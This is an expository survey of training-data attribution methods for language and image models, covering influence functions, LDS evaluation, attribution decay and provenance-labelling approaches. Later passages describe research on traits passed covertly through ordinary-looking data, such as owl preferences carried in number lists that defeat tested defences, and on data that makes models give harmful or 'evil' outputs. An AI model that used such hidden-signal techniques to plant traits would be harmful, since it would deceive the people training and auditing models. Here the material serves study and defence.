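The influence function formula gives the same number if z and z′ swap places. So, to a first approximation, the effect of a training document on an output should match the effect that training on the output would have on the document. Researchers proposed this as the "mirrored influence hypothesis" in 2024, and it suggests a way to avoid calculating a gradient for every document for each output someone asks about.

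In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a generated text and make two copies of the model. They train each copy for ten steps, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. To limit damage to everything else the model has learned, they take smaller steps in parameters that matter more to the training data. They then compute the loss on each training example under both copies and rank the examples by the absolute difference. Each new output requires two passes over the training data, though without gradients. The ranking also doesn't show whether an example helped or hurt, because it uses the absolute difference.

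The researchers tested the ranking with the tail-patch score (one extra training step on the top examples), but counted changes in the probability of the text in either direction. With a model trained on 230 million tokens from Wikipedia, their method's top ten examples changed the probability by 78%. Ten examples from BM25, a standard keyword search, changed it by 57%, and ten from the gradient method TrackStar changed it by 9%, about the same as ten random ones. BM25 did better when only the top example counted. The researchers also removed the top examples and retrained from scratch. Removing their method's choices raised the loss more than removing those of BM25, TrackStar or a search by text embeddings. This test is closer to the definition of influence, but it covered only four generated sentences.

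### The linear datamodeling score

The most direct check is to correlate the estimates with the results of leave-one-out retraining, but in a large dataset random variation usually hides the effect of a single example. Many researchers therefore use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a four-step method that was introduced with TRAK in 2023 and builds on datamodels.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, usually with half the examples in each.
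2. For each subset, add up the estimated influences of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
3. Train a model on each subset and record its actual output for the test case.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Average the result over test cases.

Suppose the lender has only four past loans, A to D, and a method estimates that they move a new applicant's probability of failure by +5, +2, +1 and −3 points. There are six ways to choose two of the four loans:

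| Loans kept | Predicted sum | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | +7 | 6 | 36.0% | 5 |
| A, C | +6 | 5 | 37.4% | 6 |
| B, C | +3 | 4 | 34.1% | 4 |
| A, D | +2 | 3 | 32.2% | 2 |
| B, D | −1 | 2 | 33.5% | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 1 | 31.0% | 1 |

Four subsets are each one rank out of place, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (6 × 35), or 0.89. A perfect ordering would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.

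The LDS only measures how well a method ranks effects, so a method that made every effect ten times too small would get the same score. It also tests the effect of removing half the data, whereas a person who asks about one loan wants to know the effect of removing that loan. Finally, it assumes that the influence of a group of examples is the sum of their individual influences. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different patterns of joint effects can produce the same individual scores, and the LDS cannot distinguish these patterns once it has reduced them to a sum.

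The LDS takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining. *LoRIF* trained 500 copies of GPT2-small, five for each of 100 subsets. The retraining results do not depend on the method under test, so researchers can share them. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses published results for 100 subsets. For models too large to retrain, *LoRIF* relies on the tail-patch score. In its small-model tests, methods with a higher LDS also tended to have a higher tail-patch score, except for RepSim, the similarity search.

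### How random seeds blur the true answer

Even on the same subset, part of a model's output varies with the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. A method can't predict that part of the output, so it loses points for something that has nothing to do with influence. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how many. Let λ be the variance between runs on one subset divided by the variance between the average outputs of different subsets. If R runs are averaged for each subset, then

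measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

This holds for ordinary correlation and closely for rank correlation. They estimated λ from thousands of retrained models (12,000 for CIFAR-10 alone). The table applies the formula to a perfect method, with a true correlation of 1:

| Model and data | λ | Best possible score, 1 run | Best possible score, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
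| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI questions | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In the image task, randomness in training changed the output more than replacing half the data did. Much of the difference between the image and language tasks is probably because the two language models started from a fixed pretrained model, while the image networks started from random parameters. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies report the number of runs. Vary and colleagues showed how to estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their correction reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

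EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, reached a respectable LDS of 0.464 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. If predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed, as they were in these tests, this score means the method ranks two random subsets correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful for studying how data shape a model in general, but it is a weak basis for saying which documents were responsible for a particular output.

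### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed the randomness differently, by replaying a training run with the data in the same order and leaving one example out of one step. The effect they measured applies only to that run. If an example appears in several passes over the data, leaving it out of one step also has a different effect from never training on it.

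The largest avoidable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent. Most modern models use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to running averages of earlier gradients, so leaving out an example also changes those averages and every later step that depends on them. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared the two with actual retraining. These are the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried:

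| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
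| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The correct formula improved the estimates in every setting, but it still often failed at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. Each training step adds a little error, and larger steps add more. These errors build up until training ends, so the influence of examples seen early in training is the hardest to estimate. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed much less.

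Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate each example's error from the original run, without retraining. In their tests, these estimates correlated with the true size of the error at 0.83 to 0.89, so a user could at least tell which scores to distrust.

Liu and colleagues later confirmed that these methods can be accurate over short runs. They trained GPT-2 on 512 short texts, with 32 texts per step, so the run lasted only 16 steps. They then replayed it without each of 50 texts in turn. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.845 for the AdamW formula and 0.833 for MAGIC.

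### Testing attribution while a model learns arithmetic

*MathaMAGICal* covers much longer training runs. The researchers trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and lines of code. The models saw problems that multiply and then add, but never the reverse, which the researchers tested with 200 problems such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The larger model eventually solved all 200.

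MAGIC could not explain the full run. In the 86-million-parameter model, the values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step over 30,518 steps. Even 0.4% growth over that many steps multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and standard 32-bit arithmetic can't hold anything above about 10³⁸. The calculation overflowed, and 45% of the scores were not usable numbers. Capping the growth fixed the overflow, but the scores were still inaccurate. The LDS was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another, neither distinguishable from chance with 12 subsets each.

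Over short stretches of training, the same method worked very well. The researchers took four windows of 100 steps from the larger model's training, starting when it solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems. They removed random sets of text blocks from each window and retrained from its starting checkpoint. The LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and about 0.99 in three. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, without following the updates, scored near zero. In the smaller model, however, extending a window to 400 steps lowered the LDS to −0.08, though the batch size also changed, so window length may not be the only cause.

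Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer and rescored the same blocks, the new rankings had a correlation of −0.01 to 0.09 with the old ones. A block's rank in one run was therefore of little or no use for predicting its rank in another. The formats of the most influential blocks were more stable. In each run, worked examples and single facts appeared two to three times as often as expected among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%.

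Deleting all the data in one format showed more clearly what the model needed. Without worked examples, the larger model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same amount of random data. It solved 126 without single facts and 139 without code. The test problems used the same layout as the worked examples, so the model may have depended partly on the layout rather than the arithmetic. Explaining a prediction by one block still describes this particular model, but it does not support a general claim that such a block teaches arithmetic.

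### Finding the source of an invented fact

Researchers can also test attribution by planting facts whose source is known. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented functions and rules. For example, one function returned the same value for every input. The model could only have learned this from the planted documents, so a good method should rank those documents first.

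With one document per function, TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per function, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. When irrelevant documents worded like the test question were added, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25, a keyword search, did well throughout because the invented names were rare words and easy to match. A method that misses nearly all 50 documents gives a poor account of where the answer came from. However, being a source is not quite the same as being influential, since removing one of 50 documents on the same function may change little.

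Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the methods treat individual tokens. Usually only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution. The standard loss makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once the model has learned the fact and gives that token a probability of 99%, the factor reduces the token's gradient by 99%.

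They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks this factor, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, the share of planted documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. They then removed the top-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset and retrained the model. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% before. For EK-FAC, the drop in accuracy grew from 30% to 46% with both changes.

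The improvement is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the influence function formula uses gradients of the training loss. But the improvement suggests that some of the poor attribution results in language models come from how researchers set up the calculation and could be fixed.

### Do different methods pick the same examples?

If several methods all measured influence well, they would largely agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, and shared words.

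Methods that used different kinds of information mostly disagreed. Rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. In an easier test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. The only pair of different kinds to exceed 65% was embeddings and shared words. The pattern was similar across models and tasks.

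Even methods of the same kind agreed less than that test suggests. Simple gradient comparisons predicted the results of a Hessian-based method well, but the full rankings had negligible correlation. This is possible because the prediction test fits a separate rule for each test case, and the rule can reverse the order if that works better. High accuracy therefore shows that one set of scores contains information about the other, but the two lists may still have different documents at the top.

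The study did not retrain any models to check which methods were right. Because the methods disagree, someone could choose the one that gives a convenient answer, a risk that Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge. A company that wanted to play down its use of certain documents could try several methods and publish the results from one that ranked those documents low. A list of influential examples means little unless it comes with the name of the method and evidence that the method works on a comparable model.

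### Past influence and future usefulness

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the most influential past examples need not be the best ones to train on next, so collecting more data like them may not be the best choice. A document from which the model learned a skill may add nothing once the model has that skill, while a document that was too advanced earlier may have become useful. The value of new data depends on what the model has already learned, on the rest of the data and on how much training remains.

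Influence scores can guide training if they measure how useful an example is to the model at the current step. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B and, at every step, used the current model to score the batch and drop the half whose gradients fitted worst with the target task of summarising conversations. Perplexity on that task, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 6.31 to 5.11. Deng and colleagues similarly found that looking only a few steps ahead often selected data as well as, or better than, scoring the whole run, because errors had less time to build up.

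Removing influential data can also have less effect than hoped. Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment that used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made perplexity 21% worse. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

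Matlin and colleagues conclude that attribution is distinctively useful for explanation, since methods that need less computation can already select data. But they hold explanations to a separate standard. An influence score is evidence that a document contributed, but it doesn't show why. If the top documents are all about divorce, it is only a hypothesis that they contributed because of their topic, since their source, writing style or a few shared words could produce the same ranking. Testing the hypothesis means changing that property in the data and retraining. For application 48, the lender could report that certain past defaults raised the estimate if its method had passed a retraining check on that model. It would need a further experiment to say that they did so because the borrowers were consolidating debts, and another to decide whether to keep those loans in the next model.

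## What if no single training example made the difference?

The methods described so far estimate how an output would change if one training example were missing. If an image generator was trained on a large collection, its output might hardly change, whichever example was left out. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) calls this attribution decay. The more images a model is trained on, the less any one of them affects a particular output. A more accurate estimate would not help someone find the source of such an image, because there is almost no effect to measure.

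### Switching off the parts that saw an image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. One of Dai and Gifford's models was trained on public domain art by 744 artists, so leave-one-out retraining for every artist would mean training 744 more models and generating an image from each with the same noise and prompt.

They avoided the retraining with a design they call a diffusion ensemble, a set of diffusion models, or components, trained separately on different but overlapping parts of the data. At each step, the ensemble averages the components' predictions. Removing a painter means switching off every component trained on the painter's work and generating the image again with the rest. None of the remaining components trained on that work, so the result is exact for this kind of model.

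Switching off those components must not remove anyone else. Suppose there are four components and six artists, and each artist's work goes to a different pair of components. Artist A has components 1 and 2. With those two off, every other artist still has component 3 or 4, because nobody else has the same pair. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier preprint by Dai and Gifford (2024), used 22 components for most of its ensembles, and there are 705,432 ways to choose 11 out of 22.

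For each generated image y, the researchers produced a full set of alternatives, one for each unit of training data left out. A unit can be a single image, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. The counterfactual radius is the distance from y to the alternative that differs most:

CR(y) = max over i of d(y, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the image generated without unit i, and d measures how different two images are. If the radius is small, even the most important unit made little difference. Dai and Gifford mainly used two distances. One compares the images pixel by pixel, and the other compares their content using OpenCLIP, a network that maps images with similar content to similar lists of numbers.

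They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity faces and paintings. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, so each tenfold increase in images divided the radius by about the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, training set size accounted for 85% of the variation in pixel distance but only 59% in semantic distance, so other factors also affect how much the content changes.

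In the six ensembles where a unit was a person and the two where it was an artist, the radii were again much smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest. The decline also appeared in models that follow text prompts, and when training used every image the same number of times.

When pixels can take any value, tiny numerical differences make a radius of exactly zero practically impossible. Dai and Gifford therefore trained another ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of the 3,731 images it generated, 14 (0.4%) stayed exactly the same no matter which unit was removed.

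Attribution decay also undermines the most obvious way to look for an image's source, which is to find the training image most like it. To test such a match, the researchers removed the matched unit and generated the image again. If the new image still resembles the removed one more than any other, the model did not need it, and the match was false. Some matches change for unrelated reasons, so the formula corrects for that:

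false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is how often the match remains after the matched unit is removed, and p₂ is how often it remains after a random other unit is removed. If p₁ were 60% and p₂ were 80%, the false attribution rate would be 75%. The rate rose with training set size, at almost every step in two series of ensembles trained on increasingly large sets of digit and clothing images.

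Two of the paintings illustrate the change. The closest match for an image from a model trained on 1,336 artworks was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works changed the image considerably. The closest match for an image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, and removing everything by Jones left the image largely unchanged.

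### Does the image then have no source?

Dai explained what he takes to follow in an interview with Gordon (2026), in *When AI art has no author*. His reasoning amounts to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If removing a unit of training data does not change an output, that unit is not responsible for the output.
2. With enough training data, removing any single unit does not change the output.
3. Therefore no unit is responsible, and the output has no source to which anyone could attribute it.

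The second premise goes further than the experiments. They show that radii shrink, but how small a radius counts as no change is a matter of judgment. By the strictest standard, only 14 of 3,731 images passed, all of them black-and-white digits. Dai and Gifford also acknowledge that a large model can still occasionally generate an attributable image. They cite earlier research in which models trained on about a billion images produced near-copies of training images at a rate of roughly one in a million.

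The unusual architecture raises another doubt. Switching off components removes more than one unit's influence, since the ensemble may lose half its parts. That should make the radii larger, so it can't explain why they are small. But many components never saw a given image, and averaging their predictions with the others might blur traces of it that an ordinary model would keep.

Dai and Gifford addressed this by training 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch. They used sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, with one model for each full set and another for every image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. In the 2024 preprint, they had also compared the eight training images most similar to a generated digit with the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists overlapped for 272 of 1,024 digits when they switched off components and for 283 when they retrained. About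 159 would be expected to overlap by chance. The two procedures behave alike on average, at least for small sets of small pictures. The largest collections used to train commercial image generators are about a million times larger than the set of 1,024 digits.

The radius might also shrink in bigger datasets simply because each image is a smaller share of the total. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided the digits into 96 random units, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images, so the shrinking share is not the whole explanation. Removing about 85 images from the larger set changed the output less than removing two or three from the smaller one. However, a random group contains the same kinds of digit as the rest of the data, so the remaining images can easily make up for its removal. An artist's works may have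 much more in common with one another than with anyone else's, and no experiment held an artist's share constant.

The researchers conjecture that large datasets contain the features a model needs many times over, so other images make up for any that are missing. If so, attribution decay should also occur in other kinds of model, because the repetition is in the data. Gordon says it is an open question whether it extends to large language models. The answer probably varies by output. Yu and colleagues planted a single document about an invented function, which a model could not have learned from any other document, whereas it could learn a common turn of phrase from any of millions of documents.

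Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only for single units. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that if one removed every piece of art, the model would not exist. Removal must therefore start to matter somewhere between one artist and all of them. In the 2024 preprint, removing a larger unit, all the training images of a particular digit, made the models generate that digit less often.

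Dai also discussed what would happen without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* (1967). A model trained without any of Hockney's work might still produce something similar by learning from parodies and other pictures that echo the painting. But those parodies exist because of the painting, so a complete lineage of one would lead back to Hockney, and removing his files from a dataset doesn't remove his influence on the pictures that remain.

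Dai and Gifford suggest that a company could use unattributability in court to dispute a claim that an output drew on a copyrighted work. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Gordon that courts will need other ways to assess copying. Yavuz adds that the company could still be liable for how it trained the model.

### Three copies of one photograph

The first premise fails in cases of what philosophers call overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a training set contains three copies of a photograph, and any one of them is enough for the model to reproduce it. Removing one copy changes nothing because the other two remain. The first premise therefore implies that none of the three is responsible, even though the model would not reproduce the photograph if all three were removed.

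Such cases are likely in practice because images collected from the web often include duplicates. People usually remove duplicates to reduce copying, but Dai and Gifford expect that doing so might make outputs more attributable.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that handles overdetermination. For a training example z, let k be the smallest number of other examples one must remove before z becomes decisive. Removing those others must leave the output unchanged, and removing z as well must change it. The degree of responsibility of z is then

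1 / (1 + k)

or zero if z can never become decisive. An example that makes the difference on its own has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. Each of the three photographs becomes decisive once the other two are gone, so each has a responsibility of 1/(1 + 2), or one third.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead divides credit for the result. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time in random order, and measuring how much the result changes when z joins. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

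φ(z) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with z) − v(S) ]

S stands for each possible set of examples without z, |S| is the number of examples in it, and n is the number in the full dataset. v(S) measures what a model trained on S does. Here, v is 1 if the model reproduces the photograph and 0 if it doesn't. Only the first copy added changes v, and each copy comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied Shapley values to training examples under the name Data Shapley, with the model's performance as v.

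The two measures agree for the three copies, but they can differ when examples work in combination:

| What produces the output | Effect of removing one | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of A, B and C | none | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| A alone, or B and C together | none | 1/2 each | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 |
| Only A, B and C together | output lost | 1 each | 1/3 each |

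In the middle row, removing one other example first is enough to make any of the three decisive, so all three have the same responsibility. A has a higher Shapley value because it can produce the effect without another example. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, which makes them the natural choice for dividing a payment among contributors. Degrees of responsibility measure how close each example came to being decisive, and they have no fixed total.

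On either measure, a million interchangeable images would each have a share of one millionth. Attribution decay then means that responsibility is spread across many sources, not that there is no source. But a list of a million equal shares explains very little to someone who wants to know where an image came from.

Calculating these shares exactly is also impractical for most datasets, because the Shapley value needs a trained model for every subset of the examples. Three examples have 8 subsets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Data Shapley samples random orders of the examples instead, but each order can still require one training run per example. Datamodels also give duplicates some weight. Here each copy gets about 1/4, because the other two are both absent from about a quarter of the random halves of the training data.

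### Finding the responsible group

When no single example was decisive, researchers can look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal flips the prediction. For the three photographs, that set contains all three. Checking every possible set is impossible in a large dataset, so researchers usually rank the examples by estimated influence, remove the top ones and retrain. This can fail badly with duplicates, because even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out influence would score each photograph at zero, and adding those scores would put their combined influence at zero too. Ilyas and colleagues guided their search with datamodel weights instead, and flipped some predictions by removing fewer than 40 images. Because this search wasn't exhaustive, even smaller sets may exist.

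*PALM* (Krishnan and Wu, 2017) divides the whole training set into groups in advance. The software trains several smaller models to imitate the original, and assigns each training example to the smaller model that best reproduces the original's prediction for it. It then fits a decision tree that describes the groups with readable rules. In a model of insurance fraud, for instance, one group might contain all claims above $10,000. A developer who finds a wrong prediction can follow the rules to a group of training examples and inspect them.

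To test this, they selected a group for each of ten wrong predictions, flipped the labels of 25% of the training examples outside the group, and retrained. If the group contains the examples that matter, the prediction should stay the same. The prediction changed at most 1% of the time with PALM's groups, up to 5% with nearest neighbours or clusters of similar examples, and about 25% with random groups. The nearest-neighbour and random groups were as large as PALM's, so size does not explain its advantage over them. The test shows that the examples outside PALM's groups mattered little, but many of those inside may have been unnecessary too.

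In language models, removing a group works well if the group is distinct. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 documents chosen by different methods and retrained:

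| How the documents were chosen | Share of risky documents removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of internal changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal states | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each document | 97% | 0.0% |

The 29% of risky documents that EK-FAC missed were still enough to cause most of the problem. The two methods based on internal states and changes missed similar numbers of risky documents but did better, so it also matters which documents remain.

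Rosser and Lee had much less success with the general habits of a chatbot. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on 25,000 documents and looked for the causes of seven habits, such as presenting both sides of a question or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores usually had no more effect than removing a random 10%. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feelings", yet the habit of validating feelings survived. Models trained only on coding problems also showed these habits, except for refusal. One explanation is that the model had learned to act as an assistant at an earlier stage, and almost any fine-tuning brings this out. The responsible examples would then be outside the dataset Rosser and Lee searched.

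Replacing a group can also have a different effect from removing it. In Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (2026), researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often doubted that the year was 2026. Removing the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing their responses with ones from other models removed the doubts. The researchers point out that removing a few examples can't reveal the cause if any large enough part of the data produces the same behaviour. Replacement also teaches the model something else, so it tests a different counterfactual from removal.

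Researchers can also train a model on the suspected group alone. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), training on only the most influential 10% to 20% of some harmful datasets could make a model significantly more "evil" than training on all the data. That is good evidence that the group is enough to produce the trait, but not that it is necessary, because other documents might have produced it too.

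### When the responsible documents look ordinary

Even a correctly identified group may not contain anything that a reader would recognise as a cause. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that favoured owls and generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. According to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, this happens only when both models have the same base model. Someone who traced the second model's preference to its most influential training examples would find lists of numbers, and could not tell from reading them why the model favoured owls.

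Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that ordinary-looking training documents can also pass a preference from one family of models to another. None of the 11 data-level defences they tested reliably prevented this.

The preference may still be detectable across the dataset. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the list for an unbiased model's response to the same prompt. They averaged these differences over the dataset and looked for the topic words closest to the average. Averaging reduces random variation but preserves a consistent shift. For example, a shift one twentieth the size of the normal variation between responses is too small to detect in a single response. Averaged over 10,000 independent responses, it would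 be five times the remaining variation.

When Jürß and Liò had an unbiased version of the model that wrote the responses, their best method's answers about the topic had a correlation of 0.83 with the truth. The correlation fell to 0.46 when they did not know which model wrote the responses. The words often pointed to a broad category, such as religion, rather than specifically to Catholicism. The method also can't distinguish a dataset that favours a topic from one that opposes it, and they tested it only on datasets in which every response came from a biased model.

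*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) likewise notes that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. For the owl preference, the most informative fact about each list of numbers is which model wrote it. A reader can't tell this from the numbers, but a provenance record could show it.

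## Can a model be trained to name its own sources?

Apart from the diffusion ensemble, the methods so far take an ordinary model and work out afterwards which data mattered. Another approach is to label the training data by source and train the model to output the label along with its prediction. Finding the source then takes a single run of the model, with no gradients and no search through the data. The label can also hold facts that a reader couldn't get from the data, such as which model wrote a list of numbers. Researchers have tried this with labels for single images, documents and whole datasets.

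### One output for each training image

*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) numbers the images in a training set and trains a network to output the number, or index, of the image it receives. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten training digits, the simplest provenance network has 60,000 outputs, one per training image, while an ordinary classifier has ten, one per digit. Given a new digit, the network picks the training image with the highest probability and predicts that image's label.

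A network trained only to give each training image's index memorises. It gave the right index for every training image but classified only 84.6% of new digits correctly. Kayyam and colleagues therefore set the target t for an image to its own index with probability 1 − α, and to the index of a random other image of the same class with probability α. The loss is −log p(t), where p(t) is the probability that the network gives to the target. At α = 0.5, the network classified 98.8% of new digits correctly but gave the right index for only 49.6% of the training images.

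A second design avoids this trade-off by splitting the network into two branches after some shared layers. One branch predicts the class y and the other the index z, and training adds up their losses:

L = −λ₁ log p(y) − λ₂ log p(z)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each task. In the class-conditional version, the index branch also receives the predicted class and chooses only among training images of that class, so MNIST needs about 6,000 index outputs. The table compares this version with one whose index branch chooses among all training images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Stanford Dogs has 120 breeds.

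| Images | Class-conditional: class accuracy | Class-conditional: index accuracy | All images: class accuracy | All images: index accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.2% | 99.4% | 75.7% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.2% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| Stanford Dogs | 82.6% | 46.1% | 65.5% | 84.5% |

Index accuracy only measures whether the network recognises images it trained on. A new image has no correct index, so the researchers check whether the training image the network picks has the right class. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a network with 79 million parameters gave the right index for 99.8% of training images and the right class for 91.4% of new ones, but the training image it picked for a new one had the right class only 63.5% of the time. For more than a quarter of new images, the network classified the garment correctly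 but gave a different kind of garment as the source. The class-conditional version avoids this mismatch because it considers only images of the predicted class, but that restriction doesn't make the chosen image a better account of the prediction.

Kayyam and colleagues describe the result as the training image most likely to have contributed to the prediction, but they did not retrain without that image to check. The loss does not measure how one image affects the prediction for another. The index branch learns to tell training images apart, so for a new image it will tend to pick a training image that it represents similarly. In the two-branch design, the index is also not used to choose the class.

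The paper compares the network to k-nearest neighbours (KNN), an older method that stores the training examples, finds the k examples closest to a new input and takes a vote. The comparison fits the single-branch network best, since its prediction comes from the label of the chosen image. In KNN, however, the prediction depends only on the neighbours' votes, so deleting a neighbour and counting again shows exactly what the method would have predicted without that example. Deleting an image's output from a provenance network doesn't remove what the other layers learned from that image. The paper reports no comparison with an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, such as one that uses the internal features of a standard classifier, so it is hard to say what the extra outputs add.

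The outputs also require many parameters. In the 60,000-output network, the last layer has 122.9 million of the roughly 129 million parameters, or 2,048 for each image. At that rate, the 2 billion texts in a trillion-token dataset would need about 4 trillion parameters. The class-conditional network for MNIST has only 8.7 million, but it needs data that can be divided into classes. Kayyam and colleagues acknowledge that index accuracy drops as the training set grows. They suggest indexing only representative or valuable examples, and found that a network trained on 30% of MNIST still classified 98.9% of new digits correctly. But if the model trains on all the data and the index covers only part of it, the unindexed examples can influence a prediction without being named as its source.

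They also added the index branch to a small image generator, where it picked out training faces that resembled the generated ones. In another test, they used the branch's confidence to separate 5,000 training images from 5,000 new ones, almost without error. This method could help a photographer find out whether a model was trained on a particular picture, but it could also reveal that a patient's scan was in a medical dataset.

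### One tag for each dataset

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels whole datasets instead. Each dataset gets a tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model outputs the tag after its answer only if the prompt starts with a special debug token, so ordinary users never see it.

Training uses each question x and answer y from a dataset s in two ways:

L = L(y given x) + β L(y, then tag s, given debug token and x)

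The first term trains the model to answer normally. The second, weighted by β, trains it to give the same answer followed by the tag.

The researchers first instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, two open models with 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of four datasets: TOFU (questions about invented authors), ChatDoctor (medical questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (harmful requests and responses). They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Finally, they asked new questions from all five datasets and counted a tag as correct if it matched the question's dataset.

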